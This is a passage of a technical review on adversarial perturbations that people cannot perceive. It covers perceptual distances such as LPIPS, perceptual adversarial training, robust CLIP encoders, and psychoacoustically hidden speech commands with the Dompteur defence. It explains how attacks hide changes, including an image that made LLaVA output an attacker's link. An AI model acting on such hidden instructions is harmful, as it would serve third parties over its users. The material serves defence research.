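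Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made these perturbations large enough to notice on the screen, at 32 levels or more, and found that viewers with unlimited time were generally not fooled. In what appears to be a later analysis of the same data, Veerabadran and colleagues put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. They also ran a version of the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, in which the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped noise. They concede that the noise may have covered details people needed.

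The main experiments, which included the cat-or-truck comparison, avoided that problem by using weaker perturbations, of 2 to 16 levels, and pairs of altered copies. In one experiment, the second copy carried the same perturbation, mirrored. Across all strengths, people chose the copy that the neural networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and this preference grew with the strength of the perturbation. People made few errors when labelling single pictures, even at 16 levels.

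*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much people and networks have in common, reporting that their agreement on adversarial images was weak, varied by person and picture, and often seemed to reflect educated guesses from features such as colour. Guessing from colour less convincingly explains one result of Veerabadran and colleagues, in which people chose differently from the same pair of images depending on which object the question named.

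The effect is of little practical use in an attack on an agent, because a recruiter who looks at an applicant's photograph will still see a face, even if they are very slightly more inclined to see a cat.

### What attack papers now offer as evidence

Some recent papers still rely on the norm and a few example pictures. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to sample images as evidence that their perturbations "remain imperceptible to human observers". The paper reports no test on people, but its limit of 2 levels makes the claim plausible.

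In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) use limits of 2 and 4 levels in their main tests and 8 and 16 when transferring the attack to other models. They describe raising the limit "within an imperceptible range", but report in their ethics statement that they ran no user studies. At 2 levels, the attack lowered average image-captioning scores by 90.6% on one benchmark. But it only disrupts what the model sees, and a perturbation that small may not be enough to give the model an instruction.

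Other papers test people, but their methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an attack called M-Attack-V2 and two user studies. In the first, participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a limit of 16 levels and 27.4% at a limit of 8. They therefore missed 58% at the higher limit, even though they were looking for alterations. Without the false-alarm rate, though, these figures can't show how well participants could tell altered images from clean ones.

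In the second study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all made with a norm limit of 16 levels. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. The attacks therefore differed greatly in visibility under the same limit.

These percentages compare the attacks with one another and are not detection rates. The researchers told participants that half of the 40 images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious, but all 40 were altered. The average had to be 50% however visible the attacks were, so a score of 30% means only that an attack was less conspicuous than the others on average.

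*IAP* (2025), which describes a small-patch attack, reports a detection rate of 4.2%, compared with 94.5% for an older kind of patch. The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning and saw each altered image beside the original. But they could answer that both looked clean, so the low rate partly reflects how sure they had to be before calling an image altered. Seeing the older, obvious patches in the same session may also have made the new ones look clean by comparison.

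*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) gives some support to a low limit. People trying to pick the altered face photograph from a pair did no better than chance with a limit of 4 levels, but many could detect the change at a higher limit. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed noise at about 4 levels on the panda, so even this threshold depends on the picture, the noise and the task.

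Viewing time also varies. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), an attack on shopping recommendations, showed participants each pair of images for five seconds to match the time people typically spend looking at a product. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each image for two seconds and rated its flaws from 1 to 5. These ratings measure how objectionable the flaws are, so a viewer might give a good score to an image that looks slightly odd.

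Researchers disagree on what counts as a large perturbation. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) began with an example of a "highly perturbed" image, which had a limit of 8 levels. Wang and colleagues used twice that limit in their attack on agents and called the result visually indistinguishable. Survey participants then judged single images, some of them unaltered, which makes it possible to measure false alarms.

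*SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a standard procedure for such tests. Participants rate on a five-point scale how confident they are that each image has been modified. The set includes real images and six attention checks. Researchers can compare the ratings for real and modified images to separate the ability to detect changes from a general tendency to suspect tampering. Participants know that some images are altered, so the procedure cannot measure how often a user would notice an altered image while doing something else.

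## A perceptual distance used to define attacks and train defences

Attacks and training runs produce far more altered images than researchers could show to people. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a neural network to estimate what people would see. If $d^*$ is the difference people perceive between two pictures and $\epsilon^*$ is the threshold of visibility, their perceptual threat model lets the attacker turn $x$ into any $x'$ for which

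$$d^*(x, x') \le \epsilon^*$$

This matches the "indistinguishable" standard. Nobody can compute $d^*$, so Laidlaw and colleagues replaced it with Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), a distance that Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018.

### Comparing activations instead of pixels

LPIPS passes both pictures through an image classifier and compares the activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each position in the picture. Each layer has several channels, which respond to different features. If $\hat g_l(x)$ denotes the activations of layer $l$, scaled so that the channels at each position have a combined 2-norm of 1, and the layer is $w_l$ positions wide and $h_l$ high, then

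$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Suppose a layer has two channels and 100 positions, and the activations at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If nothing else changes, the layer adds only 0.028 to the distance, because the formula divides by the square root of 100. If all 100 positions change in the same way, it adds 0.28. Because LPIPS averages over the picture in this way, a small but obvious mark, such as a line of text, may add little to the distance.

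The neural perceptual threat model allows any $x'$ with $d(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $d$ is the LPIPS distance. This set can include slight warps and colour shifts that a tight pixel-norm bound excludes.

Sen and colleagues found that distances in the last hidden layer of one classifier matched human perception poorly, but LPIPS also uses earlier layers, which keep more local detail. The standard version of LPIPS weights the channels to fit people's judgements of similarity. The formula above omits these weights, so any agreement with those judgements is a by-product of training the network to label photographs.

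### Searching the LPIPS ball

Projected gradient descent is harder to run with LPIPS than with a norm, because the distance itself depends on a network. Laidlaw and colleagues' first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), works like this:

1. Start from the original picture with a little random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the best wrong label outscores the correct one.
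3. Find the small step $\delta$ that raises the loss most while moving the picture a fixed LPIPS distance $\eta$. If the matrix $J$ describes how each pixel affects $\phi$, the problem is approximately

$$\max_\delta\; (\nabla \mathcal{L})^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta$$

and the best step points along $(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla \mathcal{L}$. This favours changes that affect the classifier but barely register in LPIPS.

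4. If the picture is now outside the ball, bring it back, for example by moving it towards the original until the distance equals $\epsilon$.
5. Repeat.

Computing the inverse in step 3 exactly would take too long, so the attack approximates it with a few rounds of a standard method for solving linear equations.

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), lets the picture leave the ball but charges a penalty for it:

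$$\max_{x'}\; \mathcal{L}(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \epsilon\big)$$

If the result is too far from the original, LPA raises $\lambda$ and tries again. At the end, it moves any picture still outside the ball back into it.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to minimise its loss on the worst picture in each LPIPS ball:

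$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x, x') \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the ordinary training loss. In each batch, training alters only the images that the classifier already labels correctly, then updates the classifier to label the altered versions correctly too. Leaving the other images unaltered improves accuracy on clean images but makes the classifier somewhat less robust.

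To save time, training uses Fast-LPA, a version of LPA that raises $\lambda$ steadily during a single run. It doesn't force the result back within the distance limit, so some training images exceed it. Training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, still took about five days on four graphics processors.

The distance can be computed with a separate, fixed network or with the classifier being trained. In the second case, called self-bounded training, the distance measure changes as the classifier learns.

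### How visible were the attacks?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with the judgements of people recruited through Mechanical Turk. In the first version of their study, participants saw an original photograph and an altered copy for two seconds and chose which was the original. They collected about 37,000 answers on 14 kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance, computed with an early image classifier called AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of correct answers, compared with 0.68 for structural similarity and 0.58 for the 2-norm. In a revised study with fewer attacks, where participants judged whether two pictures were the same or different, the correlation for LPIPS was 0.94.

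These correlations compare averages for whole attacks, so they don't show how well LPIPS predicts the visibility of a change to one picture. The revised study also shows that the same LPIPS limit can allow quite different levels of visibility. The table lists each attack's success against a classifier trained to resist that type of attack.

| Attack | Limit | Pairs judged different | Attack success |
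|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-norm | 4 levels | 11% | 44% |
| Infinity-norm | 8 levels | 39% | 56% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 69% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 1 | 25% | 92% |
| LPA | LPIPS 1 | 45% | 100% |

With a limit of 0.5, participants noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. This may be because LPA uses more of the allowed distance, but either way, 0.5 does not mark the point at which changes become visible. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that this point may vary from picture to picture, yet they use one limit for all pictures.

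The table also supports their main criticism of norms. At a limit of 0.5, LPA almost always succeeded, although people judged 73% of the pairs to be the same. So a classifier can do fairly well against infinity-norm attacks and still be vulnerable to attacks that most viewers miss.

### Results against 12 attacks

The first version of the paper tested classifiers against 12 attacks on ImageNet-100. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly. In the last column, each result is for a classifier trained on that row's type of attack.

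| Attack | Infinity-norm training | 2-norm training | Self-bounded PAT | Trained on this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.5 | 75.0 | 72.8 | – |
| Infinity-norm | 63.9 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 |
| 2-norm | 9.0 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| 1-norm | 32.9 | 72.9 | 70.7 | 75.7 |
| JPEG frequencies, infinity-norm | 18.5 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 79.0 |
| JPEG frequencies, 2-norm | 8.6 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 78.1 |
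| JPEG frequencies, 1-norm | 2.9 | 36.2 | 40.9 | 71.9 |
| Artificial snow | 76.6 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 81.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 33.0 | 42.4 | 50.5 | 76.6 |
| Spatial warp | 5.2 | 16.7 | 43.2 | 73.7 |
| Recolouring | 40.4 | 37.3 | 51.6 | 74.3 |
| PPGD | 18.7 | 40.6 | 55.7 | – |
| LPA | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | – |

An ordinarily trained classifier labelled 86.5% of clean images correctly but almost none under most of the attacks.

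Averaged over the ten attacks that don't use LPIPS, PAT's accuracy was 56%, compared with 53% for 2-norm training and 29% for infinity-norm training. PAT was slightly less accurate than 2-norm training on six of the ten, but much more accurate on warps and recolouring, which norms measure poorly.

According to the abstract, PAT comes close to training against each attack individually. It does on the pixel-norm attacks, but it was 23 to 31 percentage points behind on recolouring, elastic distortion, spatial warps and one of the JPEG attacks.

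PAT also failed against LPA, although LPA searches the kind of set PAT is meant to cover. The ImageNet-100 test used an LPIPS limit of 1, at which people judged almost half the image pairs different. With a limit of 0.5 and AlexNet computing the distance, LPA still reduced a PAT-trained classifier's accuracy to between 2.4% and 4.2%.

The researchers tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 against six attacks. Self-bounded PAT and 2-norm training had almost the same accuracy on clean images, 81.9% and 81.6%. PAT was far more accurate under spatial warps (51.7% against 14.9%) and recolouring (75.4% against 60.5%), but slightly less accurate under the two pixel-norm attacks. No classifier exceeded 8.7% accuracy against LPA.

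AlexNet agreed best with people in the human study, but it did not give the best defence. Against warps on CIFAR-10, PAT scored only 15.4% when it used AlexNet to measure distance, and 68.3% when it used a network trained to resist 2-norm changes. That kind of network had a correlation of just 0.66 with people's answers. The comparison is rough because the human study used ImageNet photographs, and the same LPIPS limit allows larger changes with some networks than with others.

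Raising the training limit can make a classifier more robust but less accurate on clean images. The revised paper reports the share of CIFAR-10 images that a classifier labels correctly under all four non-LPIPS attacks. With AlexNet, raising the limit from 0.7 to 1 increased this share from 16.7% to 27.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 80.0% to 71.6%. The share was 21.9% for self-bounded PAT and at most 0.2% for classifiers trained only on warps or only on recolouring.

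### Attacks on the measure itself

A perceptual distance computed by a neural network has that network's weaknesses. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested such distances on sets of three images, a reference and two candidates, for which people had judged which candidate was more like the reference. They then changed the reference by up to four levels to make each distance smaller for the wrong candidate.

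| Measure | Agreement with people | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| R-LPIPS, a hardened LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on human judgements | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Very small pixel changes can therefore produce large perceptual distances. A change that nobody can see may fall outside the LPIPS ball, and a defender who trains only on images inside the ball would not train on it.

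The last row of the table shows that perceptual measures can be hardened against attack. Croce and colleagues took the image encoder of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with captions, and trained it on changes of up to four levels in the infinity norm. This norm-based training also made the encoder a better perceptual measure. Before any tuning on human judgements, its agreement with people rose from 87.2% to 92.3% for one design.

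The result was weaker on a second dataset, in which people compared distorted patches of photographs. The same robust measure's score there fell from 74.7% to 29.2% under attack. In both datasets, people judged which of two pictures was more similar to a third, whereas hiding an attack depends on whether people see any difference. This mismatch may explain why training against norm-bounded attacks improved agreement here, while networks trained that way did worse than AlexNet in Laidlaw and colleagues' study of visibility.

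### Attackers can use models of perception too

An accurate map of what people overlook tells an attacker where to put large changes. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the invisibility of adversarial examples with perceptually adaptive perturbation*, built estimates of the just-noticeable difference into the norm limit. In its simplest form, a limit of this kind is

$$|\delta_i| \le k\,J_i(x)$$

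where $J_i(x)$ is the estimate at pixel $i$, which is higher where masking is stronger, and $k$ sets how strict the limit is. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack lowered LPIPS by an average of 8% compared with leading transfer attacks. This is a modest gain, and it only shows that one model of perception agrees with another.

*Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021) uses masking in black-box attacks, where a limited number of queries leaves the attacker with fairly strong noise. The method sorts pixels into smooth areas, edges and textures, and penalises changes according to how sensitive people are to them in each. After 12,000 queries, one of the attacks had nearly the same noise power as its 2-norm counterpart, but its structural similarity to the original was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for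 the counterpart.

Attackers can also exploit how people perceive colour. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, minimised CIEDE2000, a standard formula for the perceived difference between two colours. It combines differences in lightness, hue and chroma (strength of colour), with weights based on large studies of people. To show why this helps, they added identical noise of up to 15 levels to a solid green patch, once in the green channel and once in the blue. They report that only the green noise is visible.

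They compared attacks on the classifier Inception V3 using 1,000 photographs, and every attack succeeded every time. Their accumulated colour difference is a 2-norm over the 89,401 pixels of each photograph, so dividing it by 299, the square root of the pixel count, gives a typical difference per pixel.

| Attack | What it keeps small | Largest change to a colour value | Typical colour difference per pixel |
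|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated fast gradient sign | Infinity-norm | 1.6 levels | 1.06 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2-norm | 8.5 levels | 0.38 |
| Zhao and colleagues' faster method | CIEDE2000 | 17.0 levels | 0.19 |

The two measures rank the attacks in opposite orders. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which also minimises CIEDE2000 or LPIPS directly, people generally cannot see a colour difference below 1. All three averages are near or below 1, but a few pixels can change visibly even when the average is low. Zhao and colleagues report no test on people.

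Such formulas are public standards, so defenders cannot keep them from attackers. Leaving the 17-level changes out of the threat model does not help either, because attackers can still make them. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding their images to adversarial training, as PAT does with images found using LPIPS. However, better perceptual models may help attackers more than defenders, because an attack succeeds if the defender fails to resist even one hidden change.

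### Models calibrated to a screen and a viewer

CIEDE2000 describes uniform patches of colour and takes no account of fine detail or masking. LPIPS takes no account of the screen, so its value is the same for a thumbnail and a poster. Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues (2024), in *ColorVideoVDP*, combine these factors in a model built from measurements of human vision. It starts with the number of pixels per degree of the visual field:

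$$n = \frac{\pi}{360\,\arctan\!\left(\dfrac{0.5\,d_{\text{width}}}{r_w\, d_v}\right)}$$

Here $d_{\text{width}}$ is the width of the screen, $r_w$ is its width in pixels and $d_v$ is the viewing distance. For the earlier example of a photograph 2,000 pixels and 6 centimetres wide, viewed from 60 centimetres, the formula gives about 350 pixels per degree. If the photograph is enlarged to 30 centimetres wide and viewed from the same distance, the figure falls to about 70. The finest pattern the photograph can hold then drops from 175 cycles per degree to 35. The first is far too fine to see, but people with good sight can see the second if the contrast is high.

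The model next converts pixel values into light, allowing for the screen's brightness and reflections from the room. It separates brightness from colour, slow changes from fast ones, and coarse patterns from fine ones. In each of these channels it multiplies contrast by human sensitivity, giving $C'$, and computes the visible difference as

$$D = \frac{|C'_{\text{test}} - C'_{\text{ref}}|^{\,p}}{1 + C'_{\text{mask}}}$$

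The denominator represents masking. The busier the surroundings in both pictures, the larger $C'_{\text{mask}}$ becomes and the less a given change counts.

*ColorVideoVDP* comes much closer than LPIPS to the psychophysics of hidden images and inserted video frames, but its score is not a detection threshold. It measures quality in just-objectionable differences, and people may see a difference without finding it objectionable. One unit means that 75% of people would pick the better of two versions. Mantiuk and colleagues fitted the model to faults such as video compression and uneven displays, so its accuracy on adversarial noise is uncertain. It also ignores eye movements and what draws a viewer's attention. They designed it for use in optimisation, so an attacker could minimise its score as easily as a defender could use it in training.

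### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Many vision-language models receive pictures through CLIP's image encoder, so a more robust encoder could protect all of them. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned it to give an altered picture nearly the same features as the original encoder gives the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

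$\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. The features of clean pictures barely change, so developers can swap encoders without retraining the language model. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. An earlier method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to match altered pictures to the correct ImageNet labels, which distorts its features for other uses.

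The table gives average scores for LLaVA-1.5 on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks.

| Image encoder | Clean images | Changes up to 2 levels | Changes up to 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 levels | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2 levels | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4 levels | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE avoids the near-total collapse of the original, but even the best encoder loses more than half its clean score at four levels.

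Later work has focused on the text and training data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses detailed captions to guide the perturbations during training, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer text descriptions to produce more general adversarial examples. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) stays closer to CLIP's original training, which preserved more accuracy on clean images and made robustness transfer better to new datasets. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that adversarial training on web-scale data before fine-tuning on ImageNet helps.

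Robustness to small perturbations doesn't necessarily help with other changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on naturally difficult images in classification, segmentation and question answering, and robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

Of these experiments, a targeted attack by Schlarmann and colleagues comes closest to a hidden instruction. They changed the pixels in a photograph of a busy street by up to four levels, and LLaVA with its original encoder replied with a link chosen by the attacker. With the FARE encoder trained at four levels, LLaVA described the street. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that their encoder makes hidden attacks by third parties impossible, but their evidence covers only small changes. The malicious image patches of Aichberger and colleagues used changes of up to 25 levels, and the resizing attacks changed selected pixels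 by far more.

LLaVA also had no tools in this test. Laidlaw and colleagues tested image classifiers, and Croce and colleagues tested similarity measures and image filters. Their results therefore do not show whether a perceptual distance or a robust encoder would stop an agent from acting on a hidden instruction.

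## A speech recogniser restricted to what people can hear

Perceptual adversarial training uses a model of perception to choose training examples. Such a model can also remove what people cannot perceive from an input before the AI system receives it. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to speech recognition to counter attacks that hide commands where louder sounds in a recording make them inaudible.

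### How one tone hides another

MP3 compression uses masking between nearby frequencies to discard sound that listeners will not miss. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, compute the masking threshold of a recording as follows:

1. Divide the recording into short overlapping windows and measure the level of each frequency in each window. A file has no fixed playback volume, so the method sets the loudest component to 96 decibels.
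2. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that would be audible in silence and are the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands, based on how the ear separates frequencies.
3. Calculate how strongly each masker hides sounds at other frequencies.
4. Add the energies of these effects to the threshold in quiet, the weakest level people can hear in silence.

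If a masker has level $P$ and lies at $b_m$ on the Bark scale, its threshold at position $b$ is

$$T(b) = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b_m - \begin{cases} 27\,(b_m - b) & b \le b_m \\ \big(27 - 0.37\max(P-40,\,0)\big)(b - b_m) & b > b_m \end{cases}$$

Considered alone, a 60-decibel tone at 1,000 Hz (8.51 Bark) produces a threshold of 51.6 decibels at its own frequency. The threshold falls by 27 decibels per Bark towards lower frequencies and by 19.6 towards higher ones. At 1,200 Hz, which is 1.19 Bark higher, it is therefore 51.6 − 23.3 = 28.3 decibels. A second tone, added at 20 decibels, has a hundredth of the first tone's amplitude.

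| Frequency of the second tone | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the first tone | Is the second tone audible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | 4.2 dB | 15.0 dB | Yes |
| 1,200 Hz | 2.7 dB | 28.3 dB | No |
| 2,000 Hz | −0.3 dB | −0.3 dB | Yes |

The second tone has the same amplitude in every row, so a limit on its norm cannot separate the hidden case from the audible ones.

### Commands below the masking threshold

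Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to attack Kaldi, a widely used open-source speech recogniser. At each optimisation step, they scaled down the gradient at frequencies where the perturbation was close to the threshold, and set it to zero where the perturbation exceeded the threshold by more than a chosen tolerance. Given enough steps, the attack made Kaldi output the attacker's sentence in 91% to 98% of trials, depending on the carrier and the tolerance. Even with a tolerance of zero, the perturbations exceeded the thresholds in places.

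In a soundproofed room, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings. Their error rates were almost identical, at 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody recovered the hidden sentence. In a second test, listeners could compare each altered recording with the original and usually rated the altered one lower in quality. The attack therefore met the "not understood" standard but usually not the "indistinguishable" one.

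Qin and colleagues put the threshold directly into the loss. If $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency $k$ and $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold of the original recording, they minimise

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y^*\big) + \alpha \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_k\, \max\big(\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\big)$$

The second term penalises only the part of the perturbation above the threshold. The attack starts by finding a perturbation with a small infinity-norm. It then drops the norm limit and pushes the perturbation under the threshold, raising $\alpha$ while the attack works and lowering it when the attack fails. All 1,000 altered recordings made the recogniser Lingvo output the target sentence.

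Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of three tests:

- Listeners who heard one recording at a time reported background noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals. For an older attack that limited only the norm, the figure was 66%.
- When listeners heard both versions and chose the more natural one, they picked the original 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. That corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.6.
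- When asked whether two recordings were identical, listeners said yes for 76% of pairs containing an altered version and for 85% of pairs that really were identical.

The first result is good evidence that the audio meets the "unnoticed" standard, because it includes a false-alarm rate. The second shows that careful listeners could still hear a slight difference.

The researchers fed these recordings directly into the recogniser as files. When they simulated playing the recordings in a room, none worked. A version optimised for simulated rooms succeeded about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83% of those recordings, compared with 6% of the originals in the same test. The masking attack therefore mainly threatens systems that receive files or digital streams.

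### The filter and its margin

Schönherr and colleagues considered MP3 compression as a countermeasure, but expected that training a recogniser on compressed speech would only move its weakness into the audible range. *Imperio* (2019), which describes attacks played through loudspeakers, suggested using only the perceptible parts of the signal for recognition. Eisenhofer and colleagues deliberately aimed for this shift into the audible range in their defence. They accept that attacks will sometimes work but want people to be able to hear them.

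Dompteur splits the recording into short frames and compares the level $S(n,k)$ of frequency $k$ in frame $n$ with the hearing threshold $H(n,k)$:

$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Multiplying the spectrum by $M$ deletes every component at or below the cut-off. The margin $\Phi$, in decibels, controls how much the filter deletes. With the thresholds from the two-tone example and a margin of 0, the filter deletes only the 1,200 Hz tone. A margin of 6 raises the cut-off at 800 Hz from 15 to 21 decibels, so the filter also deletes the 800 Hz tone, although people can hear it.

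A band-pass stage then removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz because they contribute little to speech. The researchers trained Kaldi from scratch with both stages in place, using about 81 hours of newspaper text read aloud.

The word error rate measures ordinary accuracy. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Unmodified Kaldi had a rate of 5.90%. Adding only the band-pass stage lowered it to 5.55%. Adding the hearing filter as well raised it to 6.10% at a margin of 0 and 7.83% at a margin of 14.

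Without retraining, Kaldi's error rate rose to 8.74% on filtered speech. The researchers conclude that ordinary recognisers rely on sounds people cannot hear, though the gaps the filter leaves in the spectrum may also have caused errors because the model had not been trained on them. The retrained model's error rate was nearly as low on unfiltered speech (6.33%) as on filtered speech (6.10%).

### Attacks adapted to the filter

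The original masking attack never worked on Dompteur, because the filter deletes the sounds the attack relies on. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore built an adaptive attack with full access to the model. It computes gradients through both filter stages and puts no limit on the size of the perturbation. They tried to make the system transcribe each of 50 recordings, about five seconds long, as one short target sentence, and kept the least noisy successful version of each recording.

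They measured noise by the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which averages the ratio in decibels over $K$ segments of 16 milliseconds:

$$\text{SNRseg} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{energy of the original in segment } k}{\text{energy of the perturbation in segment } k}$$

Averaging by segment prevents one loud passage from making up for obvious noise in a quiet one. A lower ratio means more noise, and a negative ratio means the perturbation typically has more energy than the speech.

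| System and attack | Successful attacks | Average ratio | Cleanest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB | 14.44 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB | 18.50 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB | 10.63 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 3 | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB | 8.31 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB | 5.53 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB | 3.23 dB |
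| Dompteur, margin 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB | −13.56 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 13 | 2 of 50 | −13.71 dB | −11.73 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 | 0 of 50 | – | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forces attackers to add an average of 24.33 decibels of noise. That figure is the difference between 8.71 for 37 masked attacks on Kaldi and −15.62 for the only two attacks that succeeded against Dompteur at a margin of 12. In a typical segment of those two attacks, the perturbation had about 36 times as much energy as the speech. The more important result at that margin is that 48 of the 50 attacks failed.

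A margin of 0 most directly tests the idea that a recogniser should receive only what people can hear. Every attack still succeeded at that setting, and the average ratio was only about 5 decibels worse than for masked attacks on Kaldi. The model of hearing helps to decide which sounds to delete first, but most of the protection came from larger margins, which also delete faint sounds that people can hear, and the strongest results required going well beyond the limits of hearing.

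The type of carrier also affects the results. With music, all 50 attacks succeeded at a margin of 0, with an average ratio of 26.35 decibels, close to the 28.06 for masked attacks on Kaldi. At a margin of 12, only 3 of 50 succeeded, and the average ratio fell to 1.94 decibels. Eisenhofer and colleagues say the ratio is generally higher for music because its energy varies more, and that the altered music sounds about as distorted as the altered speech.

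The band-pass stage does little to make attacks noisier. Without the hearing filter, narrowing the band from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–3,000 Hz reduced successful attacks from 18 to 11 out of 20. The average ratio barely changed, from 7.82 to 7.27 decibels, because the attack put its noise into the remaining frequencies.

A better attack might also do well at high margins. The adaptive attack sets the gradient to zero for every component that the filter currently deletes, so the gradient doesn't directly indicate that making such a component louder would get it past the filter. Eisenhofer and colleagues checked that the attack had stopped improving, but they acknowledge that other recordings, target sentences or strategies might succeed at a margin of 14.

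### What the listening test measured

To find out whether people could hear the attacks, Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online. Each person heard two sets of speech recordings, two of music and two of birdsong. Each set contained the clean original, a masked attack on Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at margins of 0, 6 and 12, and a deliberately noisier version called the anchor. Participants rated the sound quality of each recording from 0 to 100.

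The version listeners heard explained 82% of the variation in their ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. The researchers conclude that Dompteur forces attacks into the audible range. But the comparison included the clean original and the anchor, which anyone should rate very differently from each other, so these percentages overstate how much the defence contributed. On the other hand, the researchers chose recordings where the attack at a margin of 12 was cleanest, which made the differences harder to hear.

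Participants had the clean original for comparison and were listening for differences in quality, so the test comes closest to the "indistinguishable" standard. It did not measure whether someone who heard only the altered recording would suspect anything, or what words they could make out. At a margin of 12, the perturbation is so much louder than the speech that listeners would almost certainly notice it. There is weaker evidence that they would notice it at a margin of 0, where the cleanest attack had a ratio of over 10 decibels.

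### When being audible helps

Dompteur changes how a successful attack sounds but does not guarantee that attacks fail. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an attacker can always replace the recording with the spoken command, which any useful recogniser must transcribe. Filtering the sound also cannot determine whether an agent should obey the words.

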